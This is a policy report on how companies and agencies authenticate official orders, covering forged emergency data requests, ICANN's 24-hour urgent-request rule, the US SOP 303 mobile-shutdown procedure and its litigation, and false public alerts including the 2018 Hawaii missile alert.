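No forged order under either law appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. The forgeries that deceived Apple, Meta, Discord, Verizon and Revolut did not rely on these laws. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the European checks work, since the e-Evidence Regulation had applied for less than four months and successful forgeries can go unnoticed. The design of the e-Evidence system gives a better idea of which forgeries it should stop.

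| Forgery | Sent through the closed system | Sent by email while the system is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a lookalike address | Stopped, because the impostor has no account | Works unless the company checks the address or makes a callback |
| Copied form with a real judge's name | Stopped for the same reason | Works unless the company contacts the court |
| Order from a real official who lacks the power to issue it | Stopped if the system enforces the limits in its database | Works unless the company checks the official's powers |
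| Order from a compromised account | Works unless someone else must approve it | Works unless a callback reaches the real official |

The system would have stopped an outsider like the man who emailed Verizon a forged warrant. It might also have stopped the Revolut fraudsters if it had covered financial companies. The fraudsters wrote from the domain of an Italian prefecture, which probably would not have had an account that could issue data orders because it is not a court or prosecutor's office.

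An impostor with a compromised account at an authorised body could do much more damage. A false order sent through the system would appear genuine, and any connected company that received it would be legally required to answer within hours.

Protection against impostors depends largely on how the software handles validation. If a judge has to log in and approve an order, an impostor who controls one police account can't obtain anyone's messages. If the officer only has to type in the approving judge's name, the impostor can do the same. Even with a separate login for the judge, the emergency exception would let the impostor demand a user's name and address.

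In Germany, users activate their accounts with a smartphone or desktop app, according to *Handbuch JUDEX Registrierung Benutzerverwaltung* (2026), a manual from E-Justiz Koordinierungsstelle Europa, a German office that coordinates European electronic justice. If users also need the app each time they log in, a stolen password will not be enough to get in. An administrator at each authority creates the accounts and assigns their roles, according to the same office's *Handbuch JUDEX Butzerverwaltung Behördenadministratoren* (2026). An impostor who took over an administrator's account might therefore be able to create new users with the power to issue orders. Requiring a second administrator to approve each new account would make that harder.

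Encryption could limit the harm from a false order. The Commission's rules let an authority attach a certificate to its order, and the company uses that certificate to encrypt the data before sending it. If the authority stores the decryption key separately from the account that sent the order, someone who steals only the account can't read the data. But the certificate is optional, and an impostor could leave it out or supply their own. The protection would work only if the authority's software automatically attached the correct certificate to every order.

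A company could also call back to confirm every eight-hour order, including those that arrive through the closed system. Charter answered a false emergency data request within minutes, and eight hours leaves much more time to check. Ideally, staff would reach someone other than the official whose account sent the order, such as the judge who validated it. If nobody answered before the deadline, the company would still have to decide whether to trust the system.

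A forger who can't get into the European system can still email an ordinary emergency data request, which doesn't require a European form or a JUDEX account.

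## ICANN's 24-hour rule for urgent requests

On 12 May 2026 ICANN, the US-based non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, published a rule that gives domain companies 24 hours to respond to urgent police requests. The duty takes effect only once there is a way to authenticate the police. The EU's deadlines for data orders, by contrast, apply even in countries whose secure system is not ready.

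ICANN binds companies through contracts because it is not a government. The rule covers registrars, which sell domain names, and registries, which run generic endings such as .com and .org. It does not cover country endings such as .uk.

### Why police want registration details

A registrar holds the name, address, email and phone number that a customer gave when registering a domain. Anyone could once look these up in WHOIS, a public database. Registrars began hiding them in 2018, when the EU's data protection law (GDPR) took effect, and police lost a source they had routinely used to investigate fraud and phishing, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026).

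In an emergency, the contact details might identify the person behind a website that threatens an attack, or let police warn a business that criminals have taken over its site. Government representatives said the details had been particularly useful for notifying victims of abuse, according to ICANN's (2025) paper explaining an August draft of the rule.

Registrars doubt that police often need these details urgently. Enom (2025), a registrar in the Tucows group, reported that by August 2023 it had counted 83 requests marked urgent, only two of which met ICANN's definition. In both cases the police wanted an IP address, not registration details. Five of the next 55 requests met the definition. Namecheap, another registrar, told ICANN that one of the 23 requests that senders had called urgent justified an answer within 24 hours.

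These counts don't show that police exaggerate, because other people could also mark their requests urgent. The counts probably also miss some real emergencies. Enom says that when a life is at stake, investigators use every contact method they have, including the phone, instead of filling in a form.

### What the rule requires

ICANN (2025) published the wording for comment in October 2025, and its policy council for generic domains approved it in April 2026. An urgent request must concern the exploitation of a child or an imminent threat to life, to critical infrastructure, or of serious bodily injury. The data must be necessary to deal with the threat. Critical infrastructure means physical and computer systems so vital that losing them would severely harm economic security or public safety. These criteria are broader than those for an emergency data request, since a threat to a power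 grid could qualify before anyone is in danger.

Only an authenticated requestor can make an urgent request. An authenticated requestor is a police force or other competent authority that has been authenticated through a mechanism set up under ICANN policy. The requestor must also attest that the case fits the definition of an urgent request.

| Step | Ordinary request | Urgent request |
|---|---|---|
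| Acknowledgement | Within two business days | Within two hours |
| Response | Within 30 days of acknowledgement | Within 24 hours of receipt |
| Exceptional circumstances | May take longer, with no fixed maximum | At most 72 hours from receipt |

A registrar that needs more than 24 hours must tell the requestor within the first 24 hours why it needs more time and when it expects to respond. Acceptable reasons include a system breakdown or a request covering many domains. Holidays and planned leave don't count, so even a small registrar needs someone on duty on holidays.

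The registrar can refuse the request if it explains why. ICANN (2025) said in its rationale for the October wording that its compliance staff would enforce the timing and not the outcome. A registrar that suspects a forgery can therefore meet the deadline by refusing, but a web host can't do the same with a European removal order it doubts.

It is less clear whether a registrar can meet the deadline by asking for more information. ICANN's paper says that this counts as a response. But the rule's general provisions list only two kinds of response, disclosure and a reasoned refusal. Sarah Wyld, who led a discussion among registrars in March 2026, also told them that responding meant making a decision and carrying it out. The answer would matter to a registrar that is still waiting for a callback with an hour left.

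### The dispute over 24 hours

The dispute began with a 2019 policy recommendation that called for a separate deadline of "less than X business days" for urgent requests but left X to be decided later. ICANN's first draft allowed two business days, with a third for complex cases. In January 2023 it proposed 24 hours. A compromise that July kept the 24 hours but let registrars extend the deadline by up to three business days in total. Governments objected, and in February 2024 ICANN published its new policy on registration data without a deadline for urgent requests.

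A short deadline is easy to justify. If police ask on a Friday who is behind a threat, a deadline of three business days could leave them waiting until the following Wednesday. ICANN's Board wrote in June 2024 that business days were not fit for purpose and that truly imminent threats called for "minutes or hours rather than days". Registrars and registries said they already often met or exceeded expectations for responding. Governments still wanted a common rule, and other registrars' good practice does little to help police who need an answer from a slow one.

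The registrars' strongest argument is that within those hours they must authenticate the sender, judge whether the case is urgent and decide whether the law lets them disclose the data. Enom pointed out that many registrars have no legal department and may need to hire outside counsel. Registrars also told ICANN that smaller firms face significant liability if they release data without a thorough review, and that an authenticated request doesn't protect them from it.

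Enom also argued that a fixed deadline would put its business at risk when it insisted on a warrant. This argument is less convincing, because a refusal with reasons would satisfy the rule. Judging whether a request is urgent is the harder problem. Government representatives said that police would state the kind of threat involved but would not reveal details of an investigation. A registrar may therefore have little more than an officer's word that lives are at risk.

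Some participants thought 24 hours was too long, and that a registrar could release the data within minutes once it knew the sender was a police officer. Such a fast release would help in a real kidnapping, but it would also give the data to an impostor with a compromised account before anyone could call back to check the request.

### Why the deadline waits for authentication

In October 2024, governments proposed splitting the work between two groups. One would look for a way to authenticate police, and the other would set a deadline, assuming the sender was already authenticated. This ended the deadlock because registrars no longer had to agree to verify an unknown sender's identity within 24 hours.

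ICANN's August 2025 draft would also have applied the deadline to requests from police whom a registrar had authenticated through its own process. Registrars and registries found this confusing, and the October version dropped it. ICANN (2026) told registrars in May that they did not need to act yet and that it would notify them again when the duty took effect.

The 2019 recommendation never mentioned authentication, so the policy council and the Board then had to deal with that gap too. Governments had argued that a new policy process was neither necessary nor desirable. The council left the question to a smaller team, which had not yet started work and would also revise ICANN's plans for a permanent system of access to hidden data. Murphy (2026), in *Cops get special Whois access rights*, reported a target of January 2027 for the team's recommendations and called the new powers "toothless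 for now". A Canadian government representative told colleagues in June that the team would deliver its final recommendations to the Board by February, according to a transcript published by ICANN (2026).

Delaying the 24-hour rule leaves police with a genuine emergency no guarantee of an answer within a day. Registrars can still choose to answer quickly, and the counts from Enom and Namecheap suggest that few cases are affected, but a single delayed answer could be very serious.

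The delay keeps forgers from using the deadline to rush a registrar. Until the mechanism exists, anyone who emails a registrar claiming that ICANN's rule requires an answer within 24 hours is mistaken or lying. An officer might misunderstand the rule in good faith, so the claim is a reason to call back rather than to refuse. The delay doesn't stop ordinary forged requests, which registrars must still catch with their own checks.

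### Police email lists and police logins

The Public Safety Working Group, which represents law enforcement interests among the governments that advise ICANN, has worked on a short-term and a long-term solution. The short-term one is a list of the email domains that police forces use. By September 2025, the FBI and Europol had given ICANN their lists and INTERPOL was collecting addresses from its member countries, according to *Update on Law Enforcement Authentication Efforts Post-ICANN83*, forwarded by Aikman-Scalese (2025).

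ICANN's *RrSG Membership Work Session (3 of 3)* (2026) records that Reg Levy of Tucows welcomed the list at the registrars' March meeting. She said that German police deliberately send email from different domains than their websites use, which makes it hard for a foreign registrar to authenticate their requests. A list would solve that problem and expose most lookalike addresses. It would not have helped Discord, because the forger wrote from a real police account.

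A list also has to be kept up to date. Aikman-Scalese, a member of the policy council, asked how ICANN would verify addresses and remove old ones. She also wanted a warning that ICANN did not guarantee the addresses and that registrars should make their own checks (Aikman-Scalese, 2026, *Urgent Requests for Lawful Disclosure of Nonpublic Registration Data*). Such a warning is sensible, but a tired reviewer may still approve a request just because the sender's address is on the list.

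The long-term solution would replace the email with a login. An officer would sign in through their own agency's system, which would confirm the officer's status and agency to ICANN's Registration Data Request Service, a website that passes requests to registrars. Agencies would also name the staff allowed to file requests, so a login stolen from any other officer should be useless. At present the service requires only an ICANN account, according to VPNLab.io's *Domain regulator ICANN tests fast police access to hidden domain owner data* (2026).

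This could partly answer Nicholas Weaver's doubt about whether the FBI could vouch for small police departments. The FBI would have checked the officer in advance, and an agency could end a departing officer's access to every participating registrar by closing one account. But Levy noted that registrars would lose the technical details of an email's route, which they now use to detect forgeries. They would depend on the agency to notice a compromised account.

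The request service also reaches too few companies. Registrars join voluntarily, and VPNLab.io reported that when the service's two-year pilot ended in November 2025, the 80 registrars taking part covered 46% of domains. The 24-hour rule will apply to every registrar, so ICANN will have to bring the rest into the service or give police another authenticated way to reach them.

### The December 2026 tests

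After participants called for more openness, the Board asked ICANN's staff to lead the technical work, as its chair explained in a letter of 13 May (Sinha, 2026, *24-hour Urgent Request Timeline and Authentication Mechanism*). ICANN's *Call for Participation* (2026) then invited police, registrars and others to join a group that would advise on the tests but not make policy.

On 16 November ICANN announced that in December it would begin testing two existing identity systems, the FBI's Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal and INTERPOL's Global Digital Police Identity. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports that the tests will examine whether these systems can pass an officer's status and agency to the request service through SAML, a common standard for logging in to one system with an account from another. The tests will not involve live requests or a full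 trial with registrars.

The tests can therefore show that the connection works, but not how a registrar would handle a suspicious request at night. ICANN is still considering how long a login should remain valid, whether to verify each request or a whole session, and what to do about compromised accounts. Verifying each request would be slower, but it would stop someone who took over an officer's open session from using it to send dozens of requests.

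These questions matter in practice because hackers misused the FBI portal to send a false alert in November 2021. The flaw let them send email but not log in as officers. Still, registrars would be relying on the same portal to verify people's identities.

ICANN plans to publish its findings in March 2027, so the 24-hour duty is unlikely to take effect before then.

### When a real officer asks

Confirming who sent a request does not settle whether a registrar should answer it. *Access to Domain Name Registrant Private Data*, a presentation on human rights and ICANN's plans, argues that a request must pass separate tests of authentication and authorisation. It warns that a name and address alone can lead to someone's arrest, deportation or persecution.

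Suppose a real officer in a country that jails government critics logs in correctly and attests that an opposition website threatens critical infrastructure. The attestation starts the 24-hour deadline. The presentation recommends asking whether the request has a legitimate legal basis, whether the data is necessary and whether the harm to the website's owner would outweigh the benefit. It also recommends notifying the owner unless a court has forbidden it.

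ICANN accepts much of this argument. Its rule lets registrars consider jurisdiction and other legal factors, and according to CircleID, ICANN has stressed that verifying an officer's identity does not create a right to the data. Registrars seem to agree. In a poll at their March meeting, 91% said they would treat a verified police email domain as one factor in their decision, and nobody said they would disclose the data without further review. The Luxembourg registrar EuroDNS wrote in *ICANN 86 Seville* that authentication changes how it weighs a foreign request but does not replace its assessment.

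This assessment is hard to make in a day with few facts. ICANN declined to limit the rule to local police, and Enom receives most of its police requests from outside its own jurisdiction. According to the presentation, police see demands for a court order in time-sensitive cases as obstruction that can make them lose evidence or a suspect. But a registrar can ask why the police need the owner's name instead of, say, the hosting company's records, without asking for the secrets of the investigation. It can also ask a foreign officer to involve the police in the registrar's own country, who could make their own request if they found the emergency convincing.

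## The US procedure for shutting down mobile networks

ICANN's deadline for urgent requests is on hold until registrars can authenticate the police. In 2006, the US government named a body to authenticate orders to shut down mobile networks, after officials had cut service in New York without warning the phone companies.

### The 2005 tunnel shutdowns

In July 2005, after bombers attacked London's public transport, US authorities cut mobile service in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels, which carry traffic in and out of Manhattan. The federal government suspected that similar attacks might follow there. Without a signal, a mobile phone used as a remote trigger can't receive the call that sets off the bomb.

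Nobody told the carriers or the public about the shutdown beforehand. NSTAC, the presidential committee on telecommunications, wrote that it caused disorder for government and industry when people most needed to communicate. A driver who saw a suspicious package in one of the tunnels could not have reported it by mobile phone.

The lack of warning also left the carriers open to deception. An engineer who sees the signal disappear in four tunnels at once can't tell an official shutdown from an equipment fault or an attack. If someone then calls and says the government wants service kept off or restored, the engineer has no earlier order to check the claim against.

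Shortly afterwards the National Coordinating Center (NCC), run jointly by the telecommunications industry and the federal government, held a teleconference on how to decide on future shutdowns. NSTAC set up a task force on 18 August and approved its recommendations in January 2006. NSTAC wanted a simple process in which the government would "speak with one voice" and carriers would receive decisions that the government had already authenticated. On 9 March 2006 the National Communications System, a federal office for emergency telecommunications, approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303).

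### From the decision to the carriers

Most of SOP 303 is secret, but NSTAC published an outline. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or a whole metropolitan area. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser designates, or an official at the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes the decision. That person contacts the NCC, which authenticates the request, asks a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the affected area.

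In the outline, the notice to carriers comes before the questions, which would make the questions rather pointless. The Department of Homeland Security's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013), filed in a lawsuit over the document's secrecy, more sensibly puts the shutdown after "verification of the facts and appropriate weighing of the circumstances". It is less clear whether the NCC can refuse a request if the answers are poor, though it would have little reason to ask the questions if it couldn't. Bankston (2012), a civil liberties lawyer, understood that the NCC approves decisions as well as relaying them.

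The questions may also help to authenticate the official. NSTAC described them as a test of whether the shutdown was necessary, but the Department of Homeland Security called them "authentication questions" in its filing. An adviser who has assessed a real threat should be able to explain why a particular area has to lose service, and an impostor might struggle. A fixed list also means a tired duty officer doesn't have to think of the right questions. But anyone who obtains the list can prepare answers, so the NCC still needs a callback.

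SOP 303 appears to provide for a callback. It contains the names, direct-dial numbers and email addresses of state homeland security officials, so the NCC can call an adviser on a number it already has. The directory also helps with authorisation, because fifty state advisers, their designees and one federal operations centre are far fewer to check than the country's roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions. Somebody has to keep it current, though, because a new governor may appoint a new adviser, and a callback to the former adviser would delay a genuine order.

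Restoring service follows a similar process. According to NSTAC, the NCC starts it after determining that the shutdown is no longer required. A carrier has good reason to accept orders to restore service only through the NCC, because an impostor could otherwise undo a shutdown that the NCC had verified. If there were a live bomb in a tunnel, a false order to restore service could do far more harm than a false shutdown order.

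The NCC also needs a way to reach people that does not depend on the network it has shut down. If an adviser's direct number is a mobile phone and the shutdown covers the whole city, a callback about restoring service will fail.

### What a single authenticating body gains and risks

Without the NCC, each carrier would have to recognise every official who might order a shutdown. If there were 50 advisers and 20 carriers, for example, 1,000 pairs would need each other's current contact details. Going through the NCC would reduce that to 70 pairs, one for each adviser and each carrier. Carriers also probably know the NCC already from ordinary outages. Under federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs and other regulations, the NCC helps coordinate and restore emergency telecommunications services.

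A single decision also ensures that the carriers act together. Carriers that each judged the order for themselves could easily disagree. If the aim is to stop a phone from triggering a bomb, a shutdown by two carriers out of three may achieve nothing, because the bomber may be using the third.

But every carrier in the area then depends on one office, which can fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the carriers receive | What could catch it or limit the harm |
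|---|---|---|
| Officials can't reach the NCC | Nothing, or a direct order from an official they don't know | A second authenticating body, agreed in advance |
| An impostor deceives the NCC | A genuine notice of a false order | A callback from the NCC, or from a carrier, to the adviser's office |
| An impostor poses as the NCC | A false notice | A callback to the NCC |
| An impostor controls the NCC's own account | A false notice from a genuine address | Confirmation through a separate channel |

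If the NCC doesn't answer, an official may call the carriers directly. An impostor could do the same and claim that the NCC didn't answer. NSTAC's outline mentioned no fallback for this case, though the secret text may include one. A carrier with no fallback could at least call the adviser's office on its published number before acting.

A deceived NCC would be worse, because the carriers would have little reason to doubt its notice, like the people who received a false alert from a real FBI address in 2021. A carrier could reduce the risk by calling the adviser's office as well as the NCC, but this takes time, so whether to call before or after cutting service depends on the size of the shutdown. For a tunnel, a carrier could reasonably cut service first and call straight afterwards. A false order for a whole city could leave millions of people unable to call for help from their mobile phones,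 so delaying a few minutes to confirm the order seems worth the risk.

The NCC can check only the orders it receives. In August 2011 officials at BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, shut off mobile service inside four stations for three hours, according to EPIC, a privacy group in Washington. The shutdown cut short a protest over a BART officer's killing of a homeless man, Charles Hill. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, a case summary, says BART "supposedly" used SOP 303, but EPIC's account doesn't mention any NCC involvement. If BART acted alone, the procedure could not have stopped it, because anyone who controls the equipment in a station or tunnel can switch it off without giving a carrier an order.

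### The lawsuit over the secret text

In July 2012, after the BART shutdown, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request with DHS for the full text of SOP 303, the list of questions, and any instructions for carrying out the procedure. DHS replied in August that it could find no such records.

The Department of Homeland Security later explained the mistake to the court. Three offices had searched their files for the procedure's name without success. The directorate that housed the NCC had not searched because it had confused EPIC's request with a similar one. Different staff would handle a shutdown, so the mistake is weak evidence of how the NCC would perform in an emergency. But the failed searches suggest that few people elsewhere in the department had a copy of the procedure, and officials who don't know about it may act without it.

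EPIC sued in February 2013. That June, DHS released the document with everything blacked out except a few subject headings, according to EPIC's *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013). DHS relied mainly on two exemptions in the law, one for techniques used in law enforcement investigations or prosecutions and one for records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual".

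Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in November 2013. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), he accepted that SOP 303 serves a law enforcement purpose but distinguished preventing an explosion from investigating one. DHS had also argued that stopping a bomb preserves evidence for investigators, which he called "too little, too late".

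DHS argued under the second exemption that disclosure would endanger people near unexploded bombs. Boasberg replied that such a bomb could be anywhere in the United States, so the description covered the whole population. He required DHS to identify the people at risk with at least some precision. He ordered the document's release but suspended the order to allow an appeal.

The appeal court reversed Boasberg's decision in February 2015. According to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015), the judges held that an agency does not have to specify who would be endangered, and that much if not all of SOP 303 could stay secret. They sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether DHS should release any parts. That July, DHS produced a new version that included some text it had previously withheld, and he required nothing more. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January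 2016. The 2013 order therefore never took effect, though DHS had to pay about $20,000 of EPIC's legal fees.

### Fear of misuse and the case for scrutiny

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defended secrecy partly by warning that "bad actors" who knew the details could make the procedure less useful, perhaps by "insinuating themselves into the process". Its concern was that someone could make a shutdown fail so that a bomb explodes, which a false release order could do. DHS did not discuss impostors ordering a false shutdown, but someone who learned how to satisfy the NCC could presumably attempt that too.

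This is a good reason to withhold the officials' contact details, which EPIC did not ask the court to release, and any question that only a genuine official should be able to answer. It is a much weaker reason to hide who may order a shutdown, what would justify one, how long it may last and who reviews it afterwards. NSTAC had already published the list of people who may decide. In *SOP303*, Peck (2015) asked DHS in December 2015 for the job titles in the chain of command, without names, and DHS's cybersecurity and communications office eventually sent him records.

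EPIC argued that the power to shut down a network threatens both free speech and public safety, and that people can't debate it properly without knowing the rules. David Jacobs, one of its lawyers, made the same point about safety in Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. The BART case supports their argument, since officials cut service during a peaceful protest without any forged order.

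Bankston objected that courts have no role in SOP 303, either before or after a shutdown, and that the people who lose service get no notice or chance to challenge it. He was describing comments submitted by the Center for Democracy and Technology and its allies, which relied on NSTAC's outline. Getting a judge's approval first would often take too long if police had just found a bomb. A review afterwards would not delay the shutdown, and it could expose a forgery as well as an abuse, because a judge who asked the adviser to justify the decision would soon learn if the adviser had never made it.

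Secrecy is also a fragile defence against impostors, because officials in every state may need to know how to request a shutdown, and they keep that knowledge after they leave the job. If the NCC relied on callbacks and on codes that it could replace after a leak, an impostor would gain little from reading the rest of the procedure. The appeal court ruled that the law allowed DHS to keep the text secret, but that ruling does not show that secrecy makes the procedure safer.

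### Who would run it now

It is unclear whether SOP 303 is still in force. By 2013 DHS described the National Communications System, the office that approved it, as a former organisation. The NCC was then part of a DHS directorate that Congress turned into CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in 2018. CISA's *Emergency Communications Coordination* page lists the NCC, and the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces still defined it in August 2026. If the procedure is still in force, CISA is the obvious agency to run it.

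The NCC has other duties, so its continued existence does not show that SOP 303 is still in effect. The procedure may also have changed since NSTAC described it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates the redacted copy to September 2009, more than three years after the original approval, which suggests at least one revision.

The uncertainty matters most to a carrier's night staff. If they don't know whether SOP 303 still applies, they can't tell whether an order citing it is routine or suspicious. CISA could tell carriers privately which procedure is current, and publicly confirming that a procedure exists would reveal little that an impostor could use.

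### How operators can check a government's order

Where a country has no body like the NCC, an operator has to authenticate a shutdown order itself. The GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association, asks governments in its policy statement *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)* to issue such orders only in writing, cite the legal basis, and leave a clear audit trail to the person who authorised the order.

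GSMA presents these requirements as a matter of transparency, but they would also help an operator catch a forgery. A written order proves little by itself, but it gives the operator's lawyers a law to check and an official whose office they can call. They might find, for instance, that only a minister may order a shutdown, not the police chief who signed the letter. NSTAC's outline names the US officials who may decide but cites no law that obliges carriers to obey them.

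Waiting for a written order could lead to deaths if the threat is a bomb. An operator could accept an urgent order by phone after calling the ministry back to confirm it, and require the written version within an hour or two. A forger who got past the callback would also have to produce a convincing document, and the operator could restore service if none arrived.

An operator can also require a senior manager to approve any shutdown. A manager is in a stronger position than a night engineer to make a real official wait for a callback, though they may be no better at recognising a forged letter. The manager can ring the ministry while engineers prepare the shutdown, which keeps the delay short. The rule works only if a manager is always on call and staff also apply it to release orders.

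GSMA also wants governments to let operators investigate how an order would affect their networks and customers, and to tell the public who ordered the shutdown. Publicity would help expose a forgery because the ministry would quickly hear about an order it had never issued. GSMA accepts that national security may sometimes delay the announcement. An operator that has to keep an order secret from its customers can still confirm it with the ministry through a contact it already had.

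Checking whether an order is plausible is less useful in countries where shutdowns are common. In July 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned internet shutdowns, which EPIC said had become more frequent around the world. If a government regularly cuts service during protests, a forged order just before a protest will look like the genuine ones. An operator there has to rely more on callbacks and on its records of how earlier orders arrived.

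Real officials were behind the shutdowns in New York and San Francisco, so those cases are evidence of the harm a shutdown can do, but not of how well a forged order would work. A forged letter circulating online would also be poor evidence of that, because it may deceive only the public. If someone posts a fake ministry letter announcing that mobile service will stop at midnight, people may panic even if the network stays on. To show that a forged order deceived an operator, investigators would need to establish that the operator received it and switched off service because of it. An audit trail would help them do this, and would also protect an operator whose government later denied giving a genuine order.

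## Forged and mistaken public alerts

An official who wants a US mobile network shut down has to convince staff who can ask questions. Public alerts are also authenticated, but by a computer platform that passes them on within seconds, and nobody there judges whether the emergency is real.

### From an official's screen to the public

Thousands of federal, state, tribal and local bodies are allowed to send public alerts. According to *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*, a page from the federal disaster agency FEMA, an official writes the message in commercial software that uses a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol. The software sends the message to FEMA's platform, IPAWS. The platform authenticates both the source and the message before it forwards the alert, according to a FEMA flow chart.

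Mobile carriers then broadcast the alert to phones in the affected area. Radio, television and cable companies use equipment that collects alerts from IPAWS over the internet and also monitors other stations for them, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). A broadcast alert includes audio tones that encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the alert covers the station's area, the equipment repeats it, including the tones, and the next station's equipment picks it up.

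An FCC official told the US Senate that neither carriers nor stations have discretion to question whether an alert is mistaken (McGinnis, 2018, in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). This is reasonable for a missile or tornado warning, which may be useful for only a few minutes. A radio station's staff couldn't check a report of a missile launch anyway. But without that discretion, almost all the protection against a false alert has to come before the alert enters the system.

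### How a digital signature works

The platform can check a sender automatically because the sender's software signs each alert. The steps below use a simplified form of RSA, a common signature method, with numbers far too small to be secure. Suppose a county emergency office has a private key, d = 7, which it keeps secret, and a public key, n = 33 and e = 3.

1. The office's software runs the alert through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number. Changing one letter almost always changes the number. Suppose the result is 4.
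2. The software raises 4 to the power of d, divides by n and keeps the remainder. Since 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, the signature is 16.
3. The office sends the alert, the signature and a certificate, in which an organisation that the recipient already trusts confirms that the public key belongs to the office.
4. The recipient checks that the certificate is genuine and has not expired.
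5. The recipient raises the signature to the power of e and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the result is 4. The recipient also runs the alert through the hash function. If that gives 4 as well, the signature is valid.

If somebody changes the alert in transit and its hash becomes 9, the recipient will compare 9 with 4 and reject the alert. A forger would need a new signature that produces 9. With such small numbers, the forger could find one by trial and error, or factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use an n hundreds of digits long, which makes both methods impractical. Researchers are still looking for weaknesses in signature schemes, and some now use AI to do so.

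A valid signature on an alert doesn't show that the sender was authorised to send it. FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance* (2024), a draft manual for software developers, treats the sender's certificate and permissions separately. A county that may warn its own residents should not be able to send a missile alert to another state, even with a valid signature.

Stations' equipment also checks that internet alerts came from IPAWS, and this check can reject genuine alerts. *EAS Digital Certification Update Required* (2024), a notice from Chapter 36 of the Society of Broadcast Engineers, passed on FEMA's warning that a certificate would expire on 28 April that year. Equipment without the replacement would then be unable to authenticate alerts from IPAWS. A station that missed the notice might not have discovered the problem until an emergency such as a tornado.

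A valid signature from an authorised sender can't show which person sent the alert, whether that person was lying or mistaken, or whether the emergency is real.

### False broadcasts since 2013

The forgers behind the best-known false alerts broke into equipment at the stations, so they did not have to forge a signature. In February 2013, viewers heard that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. The false alerts affected 10 television stations in five states, according to *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), a law firm's notice. The FCC's chairman said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that the attackers had reached alerting equipment protected by default passwords and inadequate security. A manager at one New Mexico station admitted in eWeek's *Zombie Attack Warnings Broadcast After Emergency Alert System Hack* that the station had never changed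 the manufacturer's user name and password.

That station then gave its operators a way to stop false alerts before broadcast. An operator would certainly recognize an alert about a zombie attack as false, but would probably miss a more plausible one. In another intrusion, cable subscribers received false alerts about a "radiological hazard", which an operator would have had no quick way to disprove. Manual review also delays genuine alerts and requires someone on duty.

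The FCC told every station in 2013 to change its passwords and put its equipment behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from the internet, but many did not. In 2022 a broadcasters' group, REC Networks, found 730 servers that exposed the login page of one type of alerting equipment to the internet. In a nationwide test in 2023, about 23% of the alerting units had outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates. The next nationwide test is scheduled for November 2026 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*).

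In late November 2025 the FCC issued another notice after intrusions at radio stations, including some in Houston and Richmond. *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) explains that the attackers had apparently compromised the link that carries programmes from a studio to a distant transmitter. They used badly secured equipment to replace the station's audio with their own, which included obscene language and real or simulated alert tones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*, some stations found out only when listeners complained.

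A strong password and a firewall on the link would probably have kept that audio off the air. Software that compared the transmitter's output with the studio's could also have alerted staff before listeners did. Signing alerts would not have stopped the audio, because the attackers controlled the broadcast itself.

Attacks continued into 2026, and on 25 June the FCC adopted cybersecurity rules for the alert system. *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (Coats, 2026) calls them the system's first mandatory cybersecurity standards. Stations must replace default passwords with strong ones or use an equally secure login method, install security updates promptly, and restrict remote access with a firewall or similar measure. The rules cover studio links as well as alerting equipment. A cable industry association had suggested protecting only the alerting equipment, which would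 have left out the studio links that the 2025 attackers used.

The FCC had proposed more requirements in 2022, including a full risk management plan for each station and a second login step where applicable. It narrowed the rules after broadcasters complained about the cost. In September, *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026) reported that new guidance applies the password rule to less equipment. The rules should stop an intruder who relies on a default password, but they are less likely to stop one who has stolen a strong password and can get past the firewall.

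The FCC has also proposed that stations authenticate every alert before transmitting it, but this was not yet a rule in June. Authentication would help most with alerts relayed from one station to another, since the FCC acknowledges that some stations could pass on a false one. Abolishing the relay would also remove that risk, but broadcasters and emergency officials want to keep it because it can work when the internet and mobile networks fail.

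### Hawaii's false missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasts across Hawaii warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to seek shelter immediately. According to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*, more than a million residents and visitors feared an imminent strike. The alert was false. An authorised officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, not an intruder, had sent it during a drill.

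*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the FCC investigators' early findings. The night supervisor ran the drill at the change of shift, but the day supervisor thought it was only for the outgoing staff and wasn't there to oversee the incoming officers. A recording played over the phone repeated the word "exercise" three times at the start and three times at the end, but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the script.

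The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard only that sentence and believed the threat was real. They chose the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts, then clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt, which also appeared before tests. No colleague had to approve the alert.

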